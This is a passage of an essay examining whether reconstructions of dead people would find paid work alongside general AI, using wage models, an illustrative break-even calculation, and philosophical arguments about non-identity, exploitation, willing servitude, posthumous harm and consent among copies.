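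In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) asked what happens to human wages once AI can do every job, including physical ones. If AI workers multiply faster than factories and railways, each additional worker has less equipment to use and adds less output. Competitive firms pay workers roughly the value of the output they add, so wages fall. Barnett thinks this effect may be weak for many years, because AI would also help build equipment and invent better technology.

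His long-run argument depends on land and energy, which people can't keep expanding through investment. With land included, the formula for output is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Here Y is output, A is technology, L is labor (human and AI), K is capital and W is land. Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. If labor and capital both grow tenfold on the same amount of land, the wage falls by about 21%. Technology has to improve by about 26% to restore it.

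That is easy while innovation is fast, but Barnett doesn't think it can stay fast forever. Even at 1% annual growth, productivity would multiply over 30,000 years by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AI workers keeps pushing wages down. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and labor would become scarce again. AI needs only hardware and energy, so it can keep working for less than the cost of a person's food. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that human wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

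Critics objected that Barnett treats AI as extra labor when it may act more like capital. Power looms and freight trains replaced workers too, but wages rose because people were still needed to run the machines and found jobs in new industries. It is reasonable to expect the same from AI as long as it does some important jobs badly, but this forecast doesn't cover Barnett's scenario, in which AI can also do the new jobs.

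Another common reply is that people would keep a comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, it would make sense for people to do the work at which they are least far behind. Barnett agrees, but says this guarantees only that someone will hire a person at some wage, which could be too low to buy food.

A more serious difficulty is that full automation doesn't lower wages by itself. If total output is the sum of what machines and people each produce separately, adding a billion machines doesn't change how much one more person adds. For wages to fall, people and machines have to compete for something scarce, or investors have to move money from tools that help people into machines that work without them.

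Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and AI can eventually do any job with a finite amount of it. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too, so AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

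In this model, pay depends on how much computing a worker saves:

wage ≤ p × q

An employer would pay a person no more for an hour of work than the computing needed to do that work could earn elsewhere. If replacing a bookkeeper for an hour takes computing that could earn $30 elsewhere, the bookkeeper can earn up to $30 an hour before the employer would use the computer instead.

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce exactly what they used to. In an economy that already uses everyone efficiently, this move can't raise total output, so these workers must have been adding at least as much outside the zone. Individual workers can still earn less, and labor's share of income falls toward zero as computing grows.

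Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly about land and other fixed resources. Restrepo's workers can match their old wages in the zone only if they can get the land and energy they used before, and he accepts that the argument fails if they have to compete with AI for those resources. He replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, but that would help a bookkeeper who owns land, not one who rents a flat. Barnett also argues, with Besiroglu and Erdil in *Life after work* (2025), that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as their wages collapse, because they also earn income from investments.

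Under Restrepo's ceiling, a reconstruction is worth even less to an employer than a living worker. A living bookkeeper's work saves the employer computing, but running a dead bookkeeper's replica uses some of it up. If the replica needs as much computing as a general model to do the same work, the employer gains nothing by using it. Under Hanson's wage rule, an expensive education could raise the price of a copy until enough copies shared the cost. But the maker of a general model can spread its training cost over millions of customers, so a specialist's replica has to compete with a model whose training adds very little to the price of each task.

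### What a dead person could add

A name can attract customers even when the advice is ordinary. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes several living experts who use software versions of themselves. Greg Buzek, who runs a retail advisory firm, sells access to his double for $30 a month. A chatbot of the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky has about 100 conversations a day. These customers could ask a general model instead, so some evidently want a particular person's views.

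But these experts are alive, so they can recommend their doubles and supply new material, and customers may like a double partly because they could meet the real person. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings. "That didn't go very well," he said, because the students wanted to meet him. Students offered a dead lecturer's double could still ask for a living lecturer instead.

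Ordinary professional reputation may also be losing value. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, from 2021 to early 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. The change is modest, and a good Upwork rating is very different from fame, but the finding suggests that clients care less about who does the work when software can do it to an average standard. Clients are still spending, though. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, based on research with Upwork, found larger budgets for projects involving AI.

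An employer saves money on advertising if the dead worker already has an audience. A new admissions service would have to spend heavily to reach as many families as Zhang Xuefeng did. The advantage probably fades, because each year's families are less likely to remember him.

An author's style is hard to sell exclusively. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on an author's books is cheap, and a competitor could do it with any author whose books it can get. Readers who want only the style could then buy it without the author's name.

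An employer's best reason to value a dead specialist seems to be unpublished know-how, which no general model has. But the employer can give the specialist's notes to a general model without building a replica, as with the code reviewer's warning about the old billing system. A replica is worth having only if it can infer how the specialist would have handled a problem the notes don't cover, and there is less evidence for that ability than for any other.

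People who expect continued demand can argue that cheap advice makes a trusted name more valuable. A parent with a thousand free admissions advisers still has to choose one, and Zhang's name makes the choice easier. But people trust a living adviser's name partly because bad advice would damage it and drive away future clients. Zhang can't lose clients or correct a mistake. His heirs could lose income if they licensed the name, which would give them some reason to check the advice, but strangers who publish a free persona have much less to lose.

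The dead may instead mostly supply names for work that general models do. Fashion houses already sell clothes under the names of dead founders who didn't design them. An admissions company could license Zhang's name, use whichever model gives the best advice that year, and add enough of his manner to satisfy customers. Nobody would pay extra for his name on work that customers never see, such as sorting invoices. Licensing names would therefore employ far fewer of the dead than Hanson's economy, in which copies of the best workers fill whole professions.

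### A break-even example

All the prices in this example are illustrative. Suppose a general model does a task for $2.00, and a reconstruction of a dead specialist does it equally well for $1.67. The reconstruction costs $1 million to build and test. Each task saves 33 cents, so the employer recovers the investment after

1,000,000 / (2.00 − 1.67) ≈ 3.03 million tasks

The 33-cent saving needs an explanation, because the reconstruction itself runs on a general model and must also process the persona. The reconstruction could be cheaper if the specialist's methods let a smaller model do the job or led to fewer failed attempts. If a general model can use the same methods without the persona, the saving disappears.

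The general formula is

N = F / (g − r + p)

where N is the number of tasks needed, F is the cost of building the reconstruction, g and r are the costs per task of the general model and the reconstruction, and p is the extra amount customers will pay for the name.

| Situation | General model | Reconstruction | Extra for the name | Tasks to recover $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2.00 | $1.67 | $0 | 3.03 million |
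| Computing ten times cheaper | $0.20 | $0.167 | $0 | 30.3 million |
| Customers value the name | $2.00 | $1.67 | $1.00 | 0.75 million |
| Both changes | $0.20 | $0.167 | $1.00 | 0.97 million |

If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the employer saves a tenth as much on each task and needs ten times as many tasks to save the same amount. The price of computing hardly matters if customers will pay an extra dollar for the dead worker's name.

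Prices are falling faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If both costs in the example fall steadily at that rate and the employer does three million tasks a year, the reconstruction saves less each year, and its total savings never exceed about $390,000. To recover $1 million without a premium for the name, the employer would need to do almost eight million tasks a year from the start.

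A reconstruction is more likely to recover its cost on difficult work. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an average cost of $26.54 per task on a set of hard benchmarks. If a reconstruction saved the same proportion there, it would save about $4.38 a task and recover its cost after some 228,000 tasks at constant prices. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Many employers would therefore use something cheaper, and a reconstruction would often have to compete with that.

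A reconstruction may also cost much less than $1 million. If it cost $10,000, the original saving of 33 cents per task would repay it after about 30,000 tasks. A skill package made from existing files may cost almost nothing, in which case the employer can try it and see whether it saves any money.

The employer may not keep the extra dollar, either. An estate can charge for the name, and if nobody controls the name, competitors can use it too. An employer avoids this competition if it is the only one with the useful files, but its customers probably haven't heard of the person who wrote them.

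### What could bring demand back

Emulations would restore much of Hanson's case if they did valuable work better or more cheaply than general AI. They might, for example, retain the judgment that trace-based reconstructions lose. Restrepo cites estimates that the brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. If a chip performs 10^15 and rents for $2 an hour, an emulation running at human speed would cost between $20 and $2,000 an hour, and simulating the brain's details could cost far more. An employer might pay that for a brilliant scientist but not for a bookkeeper. General AI gets cheaper through both better chips and better software. An emulation would benefit less from better software because it has to reproduce a particular brain, unless engineers found ways to simplify the brain without losing the person's abilities.

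Governments could also require human workers for certain jobs, which Barnett mentions as one reason human wages might stay high. But a rule that reserved audits for living accountants would exclude dead ones along with general AI. To help dead workers, a law would have to favor software derived from a human. If the law were loosely written, a company could comply by adding a dead accountant's persona to the model it already uses. A law requiring that the software come from a brain scan would be harder to evade, but it would help only emulations.

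The remaining demand comes from buyers who want a particular person. Restrepo suggests that live performance and other social work may stay in human hands, partly because the human touch is costly to replicate. A reconstruction offers a familiar person without a human presence, so it might not benefit from a preference for human workers. It has a better chance where customers already accept a recording or a screen, as *Fortnite* players did with James Earl Jones's voice. They wanted his voice in one role, so their demand created no work for other dead actors.

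## Kavka's slave child: can someone be wronged by being reconstructed to work?

Suppose a buyer does want one particular dead person, and a company can supply the reconstruction. If anyone complains about the working conditions, the company can answer that nobody would have paid for the reconstruction without the job, so the worker owes their existence to it. Philosophers were arguing about this kind of defense decades before anyone could build such a worker, and their best-known example is Kavka's slave child.

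### The couple and the slaveholder

In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have no plans for children but would like a yacht. A wealthy man offers them $50,000 to conceive a child who will become his slave at birth. They sign a contract that leaves them no way, legal or illegal, to free the child. The child has a hard life that is still worth living. In *ethics of procreation*, a 2010 blog post on the case, the master is reasonably enlightened, and the slave doesn't wish he had never been born.

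Kavka called what the couple did outrageous, and most people would agree. It is much harder to say whom they wronged. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the difficulty, which goes roughly like this:

1. If the couple had refused, this child would almost certainly never have existed. They would have stayed childless or had a different child, from another egg and sperm.
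2. The child's life is worth living, so he is no worse off than if he had never existed.
3. A choice is wrong only if it is bad for somebody.
4. Nobody else is worse off either, so the couple did nothing wrong.

This is called the non-identity problem because the free child the couple might have had is not identical to the enslaved one. Robert Adams, Derek Parfit and Thomas Schwartz each discovered the underlying argument and applied it to whole generations. A country that uses up its resources also changes who meets whom and when they conceive. The people who later inherit a poorer world would not otherwise have existed, so they seem to have no complaint.

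The philosopher David Boonin accepts the conclusion that such choices are not wrong. He thinks we condemn them because a bad life usually means someone has made it worse, and we forget that these cases are exceptions. But philosophers have had the exception in mind since Parfit wrote about it, and most still think the choices are wrong.

### Kavka's answer and the appeal to rights

According to *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation* (Rendall 2011), Kavka gave two reasons for condemning the couple. One is that the slave's life falls below a minimum that everyone's life ought to reach. The other is that the parents control whether the child exists and use this control to "extort" unfair terms. The child might accept the bargain if he could, but only because the alternative is never existing. Someone who finds water in a drought and sells it at an outrageous price acts wrongly for the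 same reason, even though the buyer is better off paying.

Other philosophers appeal to rights. James Woodward argued that an act can violate someone's rights without making them worse off. In his example, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of Smith's race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him. If everyone has a right not to be a slave, the couple violated their child's right by arranging for him to be one.

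Parfit objected that people can waive their rights. A slave who is glad to be alive, and who knows that slavery was the condition of his existence, may in effect waive his right to freedom afterward. We reason this way about a surgeon who cuts open an unconscious patient to save his life, since we assume the patient would have agreed. David Velleman replied that being glad to have been born doesn't mean giving up a birthright.

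Rendall argues that we shouldn't accept such waivers, even sincere ones. Suppose 1,000 people want ten apartments. If tenants can waive their right to a habitable home, landlords will choose whoever will put up with the worst conditions. Those ten tenants are glad they signed, because otherwise they would have no apartment, but tenants as a group get less than they should. Making the right inalienable prevents this, much as a minimum wage does for pay. Hanson's copied workers are in a similar position, since lenders prefer to copy the people who will accept the least.

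The appeal to rights may also condemn too many people. If conceiving a slave always violates the child's rights, then a couple who are slaves themselves, and whose children will certainly be slaves, also act wrongly by having a child. That seems harsh. More plausibly, Kavka's couple exploited their child and the enslaved couple didn't. A widow might face a similar choice if one company owned the only computers that could run her husband's emulation and demanded that he work in return. If she agreed because she wanted him back, the company would be exploiting him, but she wouldn't.

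### Who is doing the work?

Kavka's slave child is clearly a new person, whereas a reconstruction may not be a person at all, or may be someone who has lived before. Sparrow and Zhang (2025), in *(Re)animating the ancestors*, discuss systems made from a dead person's messages and images. They leave open whether such a system could eventually be a real mind in a new medium, but think it highly unlikely that any will be conscious. They contrast this with Martine Rothblatt's view that a program with enough data about someone could become self-conscious and be a "mind clone" of that person. An organization called Terasem already lets people store their emails, photographs and recollections in the hope of coming back this way.

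The worker could therefore be the dead person, a new person who resembles the dead one, or nobody. For a trace-based reconstruction such as Igor Kiriluk's, "nobody" is by far the most likely answer, but an employer may not be able to rule out the others. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests. By this standard, an employer who is 95% sure that a reconstruction has no interests still has to think about how to treat it.

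### If the dead person comes back

The non-identity problem mostly disappears if the reconstruction really is the dead person, because the company would be reviving the same person whether it forced him to work or let him go. Forcing him to work makes him worse off than letting him go would, even if he would rather work than stay dead.

A surgeon can presume an unconscious patient's consent because the patient can't answer and the operation is good for him. A revived person can answer as soon as he wakes up, so the company could use presumed consent to justify at most waking him to ask. Even waking him on that basis is doubtful, since most participants in Masaki Iwasaki's experiment said they would refuse to be recreated. They were judging a service that imitates the dead, and might feel differently about actually coming back to life, but their answers give a company little reason to presume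 consent.

Asking a reconstructed worker for his consent is pointless if the company will delete him for refusing. He needs to know, preferably from someone other than the company, that his hardware will keep running whatever he answers. The company also must not have edited him beforehand. Bradley and Saad object to relying on consent that an owner has produced through deception and brainwashing.

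A company might instead call revival a gift that the worker repays. But a gift doesn't have to be repaid, so the company is claiming that he owes a fee for being rescued. Rendall uses an example from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's work on exploitation, in which a rescuer demands $10,000. This looks outrageous if the rescuer only has to throw a rope from a riverbank, but a large fee is easier to understand if the rescue is dangerous or expensive.

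By this reasoning, the company might fairly recover what it spent. Suppose reviving someone costs $1 million and he earns $3 an hour more than his hardware costs. He would need about 333,000 hours to repay the debt, or 167 years of full-time work. But if the company makes 10,000 copies of him, they will repay it after about 33 hours each, and the company can't use the debt to justify any work after that. He also never agreed to borrow the money, though he may feel some obligation to the people who revived him.

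Rendall's case for inalienable rights is harder to apply to a dead man who wanted to be revived than to Kavka's child. If a law forbade anyone to work off the cost of revival, investors might revive nobody, including a man who would happily have worked for ten years in return for a second life. He does seem to lose something, whereas no child loses anything when a couple refuses to conceive a slave. It would probably be better to cap his debt and let him leave than to ban the arrangement.

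### If the reconstruction is a new person

Bradley and Saad describe Emma, an emulation that a company makes by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers. She starts out as an incoherent average of their minds, and becomes a coherent person only after the company has tested and adjusted her for what would be millions of years of human thought. None of the volunteers wakes up as Emma, so she is a new person. The company then rents her out for tasks such as filing taxes and doesn't pay her.

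Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her. The first is creating her at all, since it does so for its own purposes and can foresee that it will harm her. Parents can at least say that raising a child is an important part of a good human life, but a company can't offer this justification because it has no life of its own.

Emma's position seems similar to that of Kavka's slave child, since the company would not have made her without a use for her. But the couple couldn't have waited a year and conceived the same child as a free person, because the egg and sperm would have been different. A company can start the same saved file today as a slave or next year as a paid employee, and the same person wakes up either way, so her slavery is a condition that the company has imposed and could drop.

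This difference matters even to philosophers who accept the argument about the slave child. Boonin defends creating a person with a flawed life when that person couldn't have existed without the flaw. David Heyd seems to go further, holding that if the makers could have chosen to create nobody, creating a person can't make that person worse off, even if they could have given the same person a better life. The company has to rely on Heyd's view, which would also excuse parents who sold a child into slavery when they could just as easily have conceived the same child and kept it free.

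The company may be exploiting Emma even if she benefits, as it could still point out. *Exploitation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen in a transaction that also benefits them. Wertheimer's example is a doctor who overcharges for an operation that saves the patient's life. The patient consents and gains far more than the doctor does, but the price is still unfair.

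Wertheimer also answers the company's claim that it could have chosen not to create Emma. Nobody has to marry, but people who do marry have to share the housework fairly, and a wife who does nearly all of it has a complaint even if she prefers the marriage to being single. Similarly, a company with no duty to create a worker can still have a duty to treat the worker fairly once it has created her.

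Fairness is hard to define, but as a rough guide Wertheimer suggests the price in a competitive market, where neither side can take special advantage of the other's situation. Rendall uses this standard to explain what is wrong with selling the slave child. If unborn children could choose among parents, this one would easily find a couple who didn't want to sell him.

Suppose that in Hanson's economy hardware costs $2 an hour and competition among free copies has pushed wages down to $2.20. By the market test, an employer who pays only $2 is exploiting the worker, but one who pays $2.20 isn't, however miserable the job. Ruth Sample objects that a market standard can condemn an unusually bad deal but not a bad norm. If most husbands do little housework, a wife who does most of it is getting the market rate. Kavka's idea of a minimum is more useful here, because it lets us say that a copy with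 no free time has too little, whatever the going wage.

### Workers who are made to enjoy serving

The owners Caplan describes would look for docile people to copy, but an owner who can edit minds could make a copy love the job. This brings back the non-identity problem. Emma couldn't easily complain that she would have been better off with other desires, because a version of her with those desires might have been a different person.

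In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen defends making robots that are as intelligent as people and want to serve them. At the time, most of the few philosophers who had considered the subject thought this would be a new kind of slavery. Critics often compare it to genetically engineering humans to be servants. Petersen replies that few moral theories can explain why even that would be wrong, and that their explanations don't apply to robots. Part of what makes slavery terrible is that slaves badly want to do something else with their lives, whereas a robot that loves doing laundry more than anything gets what it wants by doing it.

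In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza are especially worried about AI that has human-level moral standing but is built to want to "cheerfully sacrifice itself" for its makers. One of their examples is a conscious space probe that wants to fly into the sun for the sake of science. The probe worries them even though it is cheerful, because its makers have left it unable to see that its life matters as much as theirs. They think designers should give such an AI self-respect and the freedom to explore values that its designers didn't choose.

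Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, similarly argues that designing an AI with moral status to be a willing servant would violate its autonomy. A defender of willing servants can reply that nobody chooses their first desires. Evolution made parents willing to lose sleep for their babies, and we don't usually say this violates the parents' autonomy. But evolution has no interests of its own, whereas the designer makes money from the servant's desires. People can also reconsider what they want, and some decide not to have children.

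This suggests asking whether the worker can change its mind. Emma can't, because her makers give her a strong aversion to thinking about her own values. Petersen's defense would be much more convincing if a laundry robot could reconsider, knew what else it might do, and still went on washing clothes. But the owner has a financial reason not to let it reconsider, since some robots would quit.

The dead person's own preferences make this kind of editing harder to defend. Suppose an engineer always left work at five to be with her children, and a company gives her reconstruction a love of overtime. If the reconstruction is her, the company has tampered with her mind. If the change is great enough to create a new person, the company hasn't brought her back and has given a stranger her memories, along with a desire that suits the company.

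Something can be immoral without being a crime. The philosopher Chomanski argues that criminal law shouldn't prevent people from making AI servants with humanlike moral status, except perhaps extremely servile ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead suggests design standards requiring that a sentient digital mind be able to express its interests accurately, refuse a task for good reasons and say that it wants to leave its situation. It also suggests a possible ban on simulating a living person without consent, but as worded this would not protect the dead.

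### If nobody is there

If the reconstruction has no experiences, nobody is working against their will. Living people may still lose jobs or get bad advice. Whether the dead person is wronged depends on whether the dead can be wronged at all, which is a much older dispute.

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death hasn't come, and once it comes we no longer exist. The same reasoning seems to cover everything that happens afterward, since a harm has to happen to someone and the dead person no longer exists.

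In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg replied that something can set back a person's interests without the person ever feeling it. He distinguished satisfying a desire, which produces a feeling of contentment, from fulfilling it, which only requires that the desired thing happen. A woman who wants her children to be safe after her death wants more than to believe that they will be. If they come to harm, her desire goes unfulfilled even though she never finds out.

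Feinberg still had to say who suffers the harm and when. He adopted George Pitcher's view, from *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), that the victim is the person as she was while alive. Pitcher argued that this doesn't require the future to change the past. If the world blew up during the next presidency, it would already be true today that the current president is the second to last. The explosion would make this true without causing anything to happen today. Suppose an engineer refuses weapons work all her life and, after she dies, a company uses her reconstruction to design missiles. On Pitcher's view, she was likewise harmed while alive, because it was already true that her deepest professional commitment would be defeated.

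In *Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect* (1981), Ernest Partridge argued that interests don't survive death, because a person has interests only while things can matter to them. But he thought everyone still has a reason to support the practice of honoring wills, since living people care about what will happen after they die and can plan with confidence only if others reliably keep promises to the dead.

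Partridge's view protects the dead engineer's wishes fairly well when other people can find out what the company did. Like the workers in Cullen and Li's experiment, her colleagues might write less down if they saw what happened to her files. If a company breaks a promise to a dead engineer who has no surviving friends or family, and nobody will ever find out, Partridge can say that it broke a rule we all have reason to want, but not that it harmed her. Feinberg and Pitcher can say that it harmed her.

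Neither view settles what to do about people who never considered the question. Zhang Xuefeng may have had no opinion about becoming a skill package. Feinberg could appeal to a broader interest of Zhang's, such as not having strangers give bad advice in his name, but it is less clear that Zhang had an interest in stopping good advice given in his name.

In *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information* (2017), Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi treat the data a person leaves behind as an informational body, which is part of who the person was and more than property the person owned. Companies that make money from this body have a reason to alter it to attract more customers, and Öhman and Floridi consider such alteration a violation of human dignity. They argue that nobody should use digital remains merely as a means to profit, and propose rules modeled on the ethical conventions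 for dealing with human remains.

The word "merely" matters because a museum can charge visitors to see a mummy and still treat it respectfully. By the same standard, a company could sell access to a reconstruction if it respected the person's wishes and didn't change the person to please customers. A manager who used colleague.skill to make a dead engineer more agreeable would fail this test.

The comparison with human remains also avoids part of the dispute about harm, because most people think it is wrong to sell a corpse for parts without permission, whether or not they believe the dead have interests. An Epicurean could answer that we protect corpses for the sake of the living, and that chat logs need protection only for the same reason. The comparison works better for some traces than for others. A voice or a set of love letters seems close to being part of a person. A list of security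 checks taken from a code reviewer's old comments looks more like a tool she made, and people use dead people's tools all the time.

### One signature and 10,000 workers

Copying complicates the claim that a reconstruction is the dead person. If two copies of Kiriluk are both Kiriluk, they must be the same person, but the owner can delete one and keep the other. Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity isn't what matters in survival, and that both successors could have what matters. If he is right, each copy has as good a claim as the other to whatever we owe Kiriluk.

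Copying also makes consent harder to interpret. Every copy of Hanson's contract lawyer will remember agreeing to be copied, which gives her signature some authority. Hanson asked in 1994 which copies should be punished for the crimes of any one of them. If the lawyer committed fraud before copying herself, each copy remembers doing it, and it isn't absurd to blame them all. But if one copy commits fraud afterward, the others are innocent. Similarly, it is more reasonable to hold all the copies to a contract signed before the copying than to one that a single copy signs later.

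But the person who signs gets very different terms from the people who do the work. The original lawyer keeps her old life. If she makes 10,000 copies, 10,000 of the 10,001 people who remember signing wake up without that life. She may have imagined herself as the one who keeps it, in which case she was mostly agreeing to a sacrifice that other people would make.

The copies start out identical but soon have different experiences. If only one in 1,000 comes to regret the arrangement, a workforce of 10,000 includes about ten people working against their will. A right to refuse would help them only if each copy had it separately. Even then, the owner could get around it by restarting from the saved file until a copy agreed. The law would have to treat the first refusal as binding on later attempts, or require the owner to report how many copies had refused.

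Someone who consents to being reconstructed may also agree to much less than the owner later does with the reconstruction. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a person can authorize a first version before death without settling who inherits control of it or whether it can be used in new fields. A surgeon who agreed to train students after her death may not have agreed to 10,000 copies of her advising an insurance company on which operations to refuse.

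If a copy is a separate person, deleting it after an hour, when its task is finished, looks like killing someone. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's makers wrong the many versions of her that they delete. The makers could say that these versions were suffering so much that deletion was a mercy, but then they would be admitting how badly they had treated them. Hanson's comparison of deletion to forgetting a party works only if the copy and the original are the same person in the way that matters.

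An owner who relies on this comparison should also have to accept its other implications. If 10,000 copies are all one person, her signature may cover all of them, and she may lose only an hour of memories when the owner deletes one. But then she is also one person doing 80,000 hours of work in an eight-hour shift, and she should be able to end all of it by refusing once. If the copies are 10,000 people, one signature can't so easily cover them all, and the owner ends 10,000 lives by deleting them after the shift.
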